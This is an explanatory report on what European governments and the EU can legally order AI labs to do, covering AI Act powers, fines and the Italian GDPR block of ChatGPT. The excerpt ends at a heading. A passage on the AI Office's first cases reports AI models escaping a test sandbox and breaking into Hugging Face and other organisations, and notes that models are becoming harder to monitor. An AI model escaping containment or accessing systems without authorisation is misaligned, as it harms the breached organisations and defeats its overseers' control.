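# What European governments can order an AI lab on their territory to do, in normal times and in an emergency

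## What a lab has in a country, and which powers reach it

European governments have many legal powers to give orders to a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). Some come from new legislation on AI, but most come from older law on personal data, company ownership, exports, national security and war. Legislators wrote little of that older law with AI in mind. The companies of most interest are frontier AI developers, or labs, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

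Ministers and regulators can use some of these powers at any time. Emergency powers exist only when a legal condition such as war, threat or crisis is met, or after a parliament creates them through urgent legislation. In both cases, what a government can make a lab do depends on what the lab has in the country and which public body has the legal authority to act.

### The five actions

A government may want to do five things to a lab:

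- Inspect it. Officials demand documents, question staff, enter offices or test a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, already tests frontier models, but it does so by agreement with the labs. It is not a regulator and cannot insist.
- Change its conduct. The lab stays in business but must fix a security flaw, block certain outputs or keep records.
- Stop it. The lab must withdraw a model, cancel a release or halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model.
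- Keep its technology in the country. The government blocks a foreign purchase of the company, or forbids it to send its model weights abroad. Weights are the numbers a trained model consists of, and whoever holds a copy and enough computers can run the model.
- Take it over. The state acquires the shares, puts its own manager in charge, or requisitions the lab, which means that it compulsorily takes or uses property or services, normally against payment.

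These need different laws, and a government that has one power over a lab may well lack the others. Courts also require stronger justification for harsher actions. In cases involving fundamental rights or EU law, they test whether the measure is proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessive.

### Where the labs are

Europe has few labs of its own. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, acknowledged that companies develop frontier AI mainly outside the Union (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). Most of the AI operations that European governments can reach are therefore parts of larger American companies.

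Google DeepMind is the biggest such part. It grew out of a London startup, and its British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent. In 2026 the lab's leadership shifted towards California. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to California that year, in charge of its AI research and operations. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had long run DeepMind, became chairman and stayed in London. Google is also staying in the city. In November it announced a plan to buy an office building at 6 Pancras Square, which *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026) presented as an expansion.

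OpenAI's presence is smaller and growing fast. Its London subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and does research that it charges to its American parent, according to the subsidiary's filed accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). In April 2026, when OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London, it leased an office there with room for 544. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also has offices in European cities including London, Dublin and Zurich.

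Mistral, the main independent lab, is a French joint-stock company with its registered office in Paris, according to Mistral AI's *Legal Notice*. It also has foreign shareholders. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung of South Korea. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists other investors, including the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the American chip designer Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg.

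Germany has Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, which is at the frontier only in image generation. The list of frontier labs can change quickly. David Silver, a leading researcher at DeepMind's London office, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in seed capital, according to The Straits Times.

### What a government can reach through each thing a lab has

A parliament may legislate about conduct anywhere in the world, but its officials can enforce the law only at home unless another state helps them. Their power over a lab therefore depends heavily on what the lab has in the country, which may be any of five things: a registered company, staff, model weights, computers and customers.

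A registered company is the easiest for a government to give orders to. It has an office where officials can deliver an order and directors who answer for compliance. If it disobeys, a court can fine it and seize its property. The state can also change who owns the company, but if it took ownership itself, it might get little. For example, DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that the company had one share, two directors at the year's end and £1.3 billion of revenue, all of it payment for research from other companies in the Alphabet group. Of its £687 million in assets, £459 million was owed by other Alphabet companies, and almost all the rest was tax refundable by the British state. Its tangible property was furniture and fittings worth £176,000.

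Those accounts don't show who owns the weights of the models that DeepMind's researchers help to build. A company that sells its research to the group would normally hand over the results too, which suggests an American owner. The balance sheet is weak evidence either way, because DeepMind records research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so a model it owned would not appear among the assets. A British minister who wanted the weights would have to look at the contracts between the group's companies.

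Staff are subject to the law of the country they work in. Officials can question them, a court can order them to give evidence, and a statute can forbid them to disclose a secret or help a foreign buyer. Making them do research is much harder. Human rights law restricts forced labour, and employees can resign or accept a transfer abroad, as several of Google's senior people did in 2026. Other Alphabet companies formally employ DeepMind's entire workforce, so whoever took over DeepMind Technologies would not automatically become the researchers' employer.

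A government's power over a model's weights depends on where the copies are. If a copy is on a server in the country, the government can order the lab to hand it over, delete it or keep it from leaving, and the police can seize the machine. They cannot directly reach a copy abroad, but the government can order someone in the country who has access to fetch it or switch it off. That works only as long as the foreign parent leaves the access open. Once a lab has published its weights for anyone to download, no order can recall them.

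Mistral publishes many of its models in this way. It also lets customers choose whether their requests run in Europe or the United States, an option introduced in August 2026 according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). Running requests in the United States requires a copy of the weights there, so even Mistral, the most French of the labs, does not keep all its technology in France.

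Computers are the hardest of a lab's assets to move. A lab cannot move a data centre full of AI chips overnight, officials can enter it, and it stops without electricity. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data centre. Mistral aims for up to a gigawatt of capacity across Europe by 2030, though Stanciuc notes that almost none of that capacity exists yet.

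DeepMind's British company, by contrast, had no computing equipment with any remaining book value at the end of 2024. It reported using 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of under 900 kilowatts. Mistral's 13,800 chips would draw more than ten times as much. So the machines that train Google's models are not on the British subsidiary's own premises. If other companies run such machines in Britain, the government would have to address its order to those companies.

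Many foreign labs have nothing in a given country except customers. Its government can still ban the product, fine the company for selling it unlawfully, or order app stores and internet providers to block it. These powers can exclude a lab from the market, but officials have no laboratory to enter, and they cannot make the lab serve customers whom it, or its home government, wants to cut off.

That last possibility became real in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*). Washington later reversed the order. Chavez distinguishes this power to cut off a service from the power to make an American company produce data it holds abroad. Under American law, the second power covers data the company controls,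 wherever it is stored.

So two governments can give orders about the same servers when a European subsidiary has an American parent. Chavez is writing about customers' data, but weights would raise the same practical problem. If the parent's engineers can copy or delete a file in London from California, an American order to the parent can get this done, provided some American statute allows the order. The protections on offer are partial. Microsoft, for example, has committed to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Chavez thinks such arrangements can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one.

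### Who may give the order

The European Union can act only where its member states have given it power in the treaties. They have given it broad power over the single market, where goods, services and capital move freely between them. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, rests mainly on that power. It applies to labs that put models on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters, and it makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

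National security stays with the member states under the EU treaties. So the Commission could penalise a lab for breaking the AI Act, but it has no general power to seize one because it fears for Europe's safety. The French government can act on such a fear under French law, though it is still partly bound by EU law. A security measure may also restrict trade or foreign investment, and a company can then argue that the government has exceeded what the treaties permit. Disputes over the exact limit recur, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the treaties mean.

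The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act does not govern what a London lab does for British customers, though it does apply when the lab offers a model in the EU. Parliament can pass any law it likes. British courts can declare a statute incompatible with human rights, but it remains in force until Parliament changes it. If a British government with a reliable majority lacks a power over a lab, it can therefore ask Parliament to create one, and no domestic court can annul the resulting statute. The French and German governments can also ask their parliaments for new powers, but both countries have written constitutions, and their constitutional courts can strike a statute down.

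### Statutes, regulations and orders to one company

A statute is a law passed by the legislature. It usually applies to everyone in some category, and it often lets ministers settle details later by making regulations under it. A direction is an order from a minister or authority to a named company, issued under a power in the statute or the regulations.

Suppose a government wants to keep a model from leaving the country. A statute might let ministers control exports of sensitive technology. A regulation made under it might add the weights of very capable models to the list of controlled items. A direction might then forbid one lab to send that model to California. An ordinary statute takes months or years to pass. Ministers can often change a regulation within weeks, and can sign a direction the same day if the power already exists and the statute sets no waiting period.

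A British court will not annul a statute, but it can quash a regulation or a direction if the minister exceeded the power Parliament gave or followed an unfair procedure. Administrative courts in France and Germany do similar work, and a company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court. Courts can still review urgent orders, although a lab may have to obey while it waits for the judgment.

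"Regulation" means different things in EU and British law. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is main legislation, equivalent to a British statute, and it binds companies directly in every member state. The more detailed acts that the Commission adopts under the AI Act correspond to British ministers' regulations.

### Lab L and Lab P

Real labs are untidy, and they change from month to month. Two invented ones make it easier to compare what different powers would do.

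| | Lab L | Lab P |
|---|---|---|
| Company | British company in London | French company in Paris |
| Owner | An American parent holds all the shares | Founders, staff and investors; no one shareholder has control |
| Staff | Its own researchers, in London; the parent's leadership is in California | Researchers and managers in Paris |
| Weights | One copy in the UK, another in the United States | In France only, unpublished |
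| Computers | A few in the UK; the parent trains the large models in America | Its own data centre in France |
| Customers | In the UK, the EU and elsewhere | In the EU, the UK and elsewhere |

Lab L resembles Google DeepMind, except that it employs its own researchers and certainly has a copy of the weights in Britain. Lab P resembles Mistral, except that it has no published models or American servers.

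An order to stop would affect the two labs differently. If a British minister had the power to shut down Lab L and used it, the London researchers would have to stop work and the British copy of the weights would go offline, but the parent could carry on from California with the other copy the same day. A French order to Lab P would halt the whole lab, because its people, its machines and the only copy of its weights are all in France.

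## The EU AI Act: inspection, fines and withdrawal of a model

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission direct powers over labs. Its rules on general-purpose AI models have applied to companies since August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents from a lab, test its models, call for changes to a model or its withdrawal from the EU market, and fine the lab if it refuses.

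Under the Act, the Commission can inspect a lab, order it to change its conduct and take some of the steps needed to stop it. The Act does not let the Commission keep a lab's technology in Europe or take the lab over.

### Which models the Act covers

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The Act places duties on the model's provider, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that gives a model away in the course of business still supplies it to the market, under the definitions in Springlex's edition of Article 93.

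Lab L and Lab P both have customers in the EU, so the Act covers both labs' models. For Lab L, however, the provider is whichever company puts its name on the model, which may well be the American parent. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can contact.

The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights, that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Serious labs pass that threshold easily. The 13,800 Nvidia chips that Mistral borrowed money to buy would reach it in a little over eight days if each did 10^15 useful operations a second, a realistic rate for current chips.

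According to the European Commission's overview of the Act, a provider can ask the Commission to exempt a model from the presumption if it passes the threshold but is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate. Under Article 52, a lab must report within two weeks that a model meets the threshold, or that it knows the model will.

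According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally need not comply until August 2027. This delay will matter little to frontier labs because they replace their models so often.

### What providers must do

Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 sets out the duty to appoint a representative.

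Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on against attack. The Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

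These duties are broad, and a lab could argue at length about what counts as reducing a risk. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the duties, and the Commission has warned such companies to expect more questions.

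### Dialogue, documents and tests

The AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with labs since 2025. In guidance on its new powers, the European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice". It intends to use formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, it may demand the documentation that a provider has to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must give the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline. A lab's lawyers may answer for it, but the lab remains responsible for their answers.

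If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it doesn't suspect the lab of breaking any rule. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and it may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

In July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that made it much clearer what it can ask to see. Evaluators may ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may ask to inspect and alter the state of the system while they interact with it. They can get the same access as the lab's own employees, and the Commission can make the lab switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators do.

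The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the rules do not explicitly allow the Commission to take a copy of the weights. More importantly, neither the Act's chapter on these powers nor the July rules let officials enter a lab's premises by force or seize its servers. If Lab P refused to open its systems, the Commission could fine it but could not send anyone into the Paris data centre to copy the files.

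Scientists can prompt an evaluation of a model. The Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to serve two-year terms on a scientific panel, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model should be classified as posing systemic risk but hasn't been. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

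An alert does not oblige the Commission to do anything. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 itself provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel probably has influence because officials who ignore a written, reasoned warning from 31 experts will have to explain themselves if the model later causes harm.

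### Can the Commission order a withdrawal?

Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission "may request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or limit the model's supply in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the lab. If the lab offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. EU competition authorities settle many cases in the same way. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen the case if the lab breaks its commitment.

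A lab that declines a request under Article 93 risks a fine, because failure to comply with a measure under that article is one of the grounds for fines in Article 101. The recital that Springlex prints with the Act also describes these requests as a means of making the duties enforceable. So although the Act calls this a request, it is in effect binding, and is what the previous section called a direction.

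Still, Article 93 only lets the Commission make requests. When an ordinary AI system breaks the rules and its provider doesn't correct it, Article 79 requires the national authority to prohibit, withdraw or recall the system itself. The legislators left this power out of Article 93. If a lab ignores a request, the Commission has no express power to make internet providers block the model or to have its servers switched off. It can only fine the lab, and perhaps then repeat the request and fine it again.

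The Act sets few conditions for ordering a withdrawal. The Commission may demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Act lets the Commission order a withdrawal, the harshest measure, without an evaluation. A court would probably seldom accept this, because it would apply the proportionality test and ask why a milder measure, such as blocking one dangerous capability, wouldn't have been enough.

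Article 94 gives labs the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product enforcement, Regulation 2019/1020. The authority must give reasons and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow the lab at least ten working days to respond. A request that exposes a lab to fines has legal effects, so the General Court would most likely hear a challenge to it. The lab would have to comply in the meantime unless the court suspended the request.

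If the Commission did tell Lab P to withdraw its best model, the lab would have to cut off its customers in the 27 member states. It could still serve British and American customers from the same data centre in Paris, and its researchers could keep improving the model. If the lab had already published the model's weights, as Mistral often does, a withdrawal would not even remove the model from the EU market.

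### How large the fines can be

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so the smaller the company, the larger the share of its turnover it could lose. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, the maximum fine is 5% of turnover.

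The same limit applies to all four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or giving misleading answers, disregarding a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but the current text of Article 101 has no such tier.) A lab can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

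The size of a fine depends heavily on whose turnover counts. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. On the £1.3 billion of revenue in DeepMind's own accounts for 2024, 3% would be about £39 million. In competition cases, the EU courts treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking, but Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the "provider" and "their" turnover. Google markets its models under its own name, so DeepMind's smaller turnover is unlikely to limit the fine, but a group that made a subsidiary the provider could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts.

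Before fining a lab, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The lab may see the evidence, but some of it only through outside lawyers and experts who promise to keep it secret. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each new information request or other step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

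Many regulators can impose a daily penalty until a company obeys, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows this. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" where it explains how to set the amount, and the July rules mention them too. However, the sentence that grants the power to punish covers only fines. A rich lab that decided to hold out could therefore dispute a daily penalty.

### Acting before an investigation ends

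The Commission's July rules also include a faster procedure. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures against a lab, including keeping a model off the market. It must first make a prima facie finding (one that looks justified at first sight) that the lab has infringed the Act, and the matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The rules set no minimum notice, so on paper the Commission could act against a dangerous model within days.

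It is doubtful whether this power would survive a legal challenge. The Act itself provides no interim measures against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission adopted the July rules under the authority Parliament and the member states gave it to set the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. EU law does not allow the Commission to add to a statute through implementing rules. A lab would argue that taking its product off the market goes beyond procedure. It could add that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, contains an interim power in the statute itself.

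The Commission can reasonably argue that the July rules combine two existing powers: Article 93 allows it to request a withdrawal where this is necessary and appropriate, and product law allows it to skip the hearing in urgent cases. But this argument weakens the interim order, because a lab that disobeyed what is only an urgent Article 93 request would face the same slow fine as before. Disobeying an interim order is not named among the four grounds for fines in Article 101. The EU courts have not yet ruled on any of this, and a lab would have to decide whether to comply before they did.

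### The AI Office's first cases

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through an unpatched flaw (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), two days before its new powers let it compel them to answer.

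The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Under EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading reply. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such exemption for providers that don't reply.

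The Commission sent letters to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some letters dealt with safety, and others with copyright and transparency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some (*EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, Nemko Digital, 2026).

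She did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as targets of an investigation into the hacks. Both had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The questions covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how customers use the models, and security, including whether the labs run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

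In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the labs had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings, but could do so that month. Faisal adds that the decision might slip into January.

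In its first four months, the AI Office sent only letters and follow-up letters. This fits the order set out in the Act, under which the Office first requests information and then evaluates a model if that information is insufficient.

### Training and testing before release

Some lawyers think the AI Office has no case over the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced in Springlex's edition of Article 92, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". In its overview of the Act, the Commission also excludes research and development before release.

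Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify can begin while the lab is still training the model. Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses only internally, under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can help a court interpret the law, but it cannot create a duty that the articles don't contain.

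The most natural way to reconcile all this is to say that the duties take effect on release, and that the Commission can then review what the lab did beforehand. A lab that puts a model on the EU market would have to show that it managed the risks during development. If the model never reaches the market, the lab would owe the Commission nothing. On this reading, the outcome of the two cases depends on which model escaped and whether the company had already released it or did so later. The exemption covers research "before" release, so a lab could hardly rely on it when testing a model already on sale.

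This leaves a large gap. Lab P could train a very capable model in Paris, use it for a year to speed up its own research, and sell nothing. The Commission could try to rely on recital 97, but the definition would weigh against it. Even if it won that argument, restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to models on the market, and a model in training isn't on the market. No provision of the Act clearly allows any EU body to halt a training run. The Commission might describe a pause in training as a measure to reduce systemic risk, but Article 93 would require it to evaluate the model first.

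### Military uses and national authorities

Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not affect member states' powers over national security (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exclusion refers to "systems", meaning finished applications, not to models.

Suppose Lab P builds targeting software for the French defence ministry on the same model that it sells to banks. The Act does not cover the software, but the model is still on the market, so Lab P keeps all its duties for it. A model built only for the ministry would be harder to classify. France would argue that such a model had never reached the market in any normal sense and that national security is its own responsibility in any case.

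It is also not always clear which uses of a system fall under the Act's national security exception. Public security, which includes much ordinary police work, can fall under EU law. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, public security and national security are difficult to separate in practice, and a future ruling could bring the exception into line with existing case law. A government therefore cannot count on exempting a system from the Act just by calling its purpose national security. Whether it could set the Act aside in a war or crisis depends on the EU treaties and on emergency law.

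Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A French regulator that thought Lab P had neglected a systemic risk would have to raise the matter with the Commission or use a power under some other law. National authorities supervise most finished AI systems, such as a bank's tool for judging loan applications, even when those systems run on a lab's model.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that was in force by late July 2026, shifts some of this work. In May, while the text was still being negotiated, Christoph noted that it would give the AI Office exclusive supervision of systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. The AI Office would then supervise a lab's own chatbot, while national authorities would still supervise the bank's tool.

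Otherwise the package mostly gave companies more time. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains.

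### Do the rules delay new models?

Technology companies often cite EU rules as the reason Europeans get new products late or not at all. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and uses public sources to estimate the most likely reason for each difference.

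The companies delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They seem to have counted EU and UK cases separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 releases add up to about 68.

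Data protection law was the main obstacle, particularly where companies had trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model of the day. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late, while the model ranked first. European developers could still build on it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either place.

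This study is useful, but it can't settle the argument about the AI Act. Its data end in May 2026, so they cover ten months in which the rules applied but the Commission could not yet punish a breach. The reasons it gives for delays come from public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch has some incentive to blame the regulator. The comparison with the UK is stronger evidence. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU saw more delays, which the study attributes to tougher enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. If that is right, the AI Office's conduct may affect release dates more than the wording of the Act does.

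The law is also meant to cause some delay. If a lab holds a model back for two months to fix a dangerous flaw, a count of late releases records the delay but not the fix. European regulation is also no longer the only barrier, and the study suggests that American security policy, as in the June order to Anthropic, may now be a greater one.

Advocates of firm enforcement chiefly cite events from 2026. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what labs declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations. The Commission's experience with Anthropic's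 Mythos model supports their case. The Commission asked for access for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Today it could set a deadline under Article 92, provided the model was on the EU market.

Using these powers can also have political consequences. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different statute, the Digital Markets Act. Commissioners voting on a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic will know that it could well provoke the same response.

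The AI Office may also lack the people to do what the letter asks. It needs engineers who know what to look for if it is to make good use of its right to examine a lab's weights and source code. Christoph says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and that even fewer independent experts can test such models. He cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, which recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

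## Orders to ChatGPT and Grok under data protection, online safety and criminal law

The AI Office has so far sent only letters, but in 2023 Italy's data protection authority issued an order that shut ChatGPT off across the country, ten days after a data breach. European regulators and prosecutors have since used data protection, online safety and criminal law against DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, and over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's American lab xAI. Some of these laws allow more than the AI Act does, letting officials enter offices, copy files and ask a court to have a website blocked. But authorities can use each law only for that law's purpose.

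### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach. On 30 March, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI ran the service from the United States, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also covers foreign companies that offer services to people there.

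The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the later decision to fine OpenAI, lists among the reasons for the order that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it only for users over 13. The authority's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent matters, and the four-member panel ratified it nine days later.

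According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to report what it had done. The order covered only personal data, but a chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so in practice OpenAI had to block users in Italy, which it did. Italian officials couldn't have switched off a server in America, so the Garante's leverage was the threat of a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and OpenAI's wish to stay in the European market.

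The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority issued Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which set nine conditions and promised to suspend the block once OpenAI had met the first seven, with a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- explain on its website how it used people's data to train its models, and show this notice to Italian users before they signed up;
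- let people object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let them have false statements about themselves corrected, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask Italian users their age and turn away minors.

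The last two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had separate deadlines. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form for refusing the use of their data in training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The Garante had stopped the service to make OpenAI change its notices, forms and legal grounds, but it did not require OpenAI to retrain or delete a model.

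### The fine, and the rule of one lead authority

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT came back. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the Garante and had not identified a legal ground for training its models before it started. OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026.

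The court decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong authority, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, a company that handles data across borders answers to a "lead authority", the authority of the member state where it has its main or only EU establishment. Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened its case for a fine.

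The Garante had anticipated the problem and split the case, sending Ireland the file on breaches that were still going on and keeping those that had ended before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for the split. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, when a company acquires a main establishment in an EU country during a case, the case moves to that country's authority unless an authority has already taken a final decision. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

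*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, argues that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. OpenAI had no Irish establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so the Irish authority may have no power over what happened then. The court closely followed the Board's opinion, which assumes that the receiving authority can finish the case. But an opinion cannot give Ireland a power that the GDPR withholds, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the GDPR does so here. The Italian decision, which no longer stands, was the only one of its kind in Europe to have become final, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

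The judgment did not affect the 2023 block, because OpenAI had challenged only the later decision. The data protection authority of any member state can therefore still order a lab with no establishment in the EU to stop. The Garante has continued to act against such companies. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, partly for appointing an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

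### Urgent orders under Article 66

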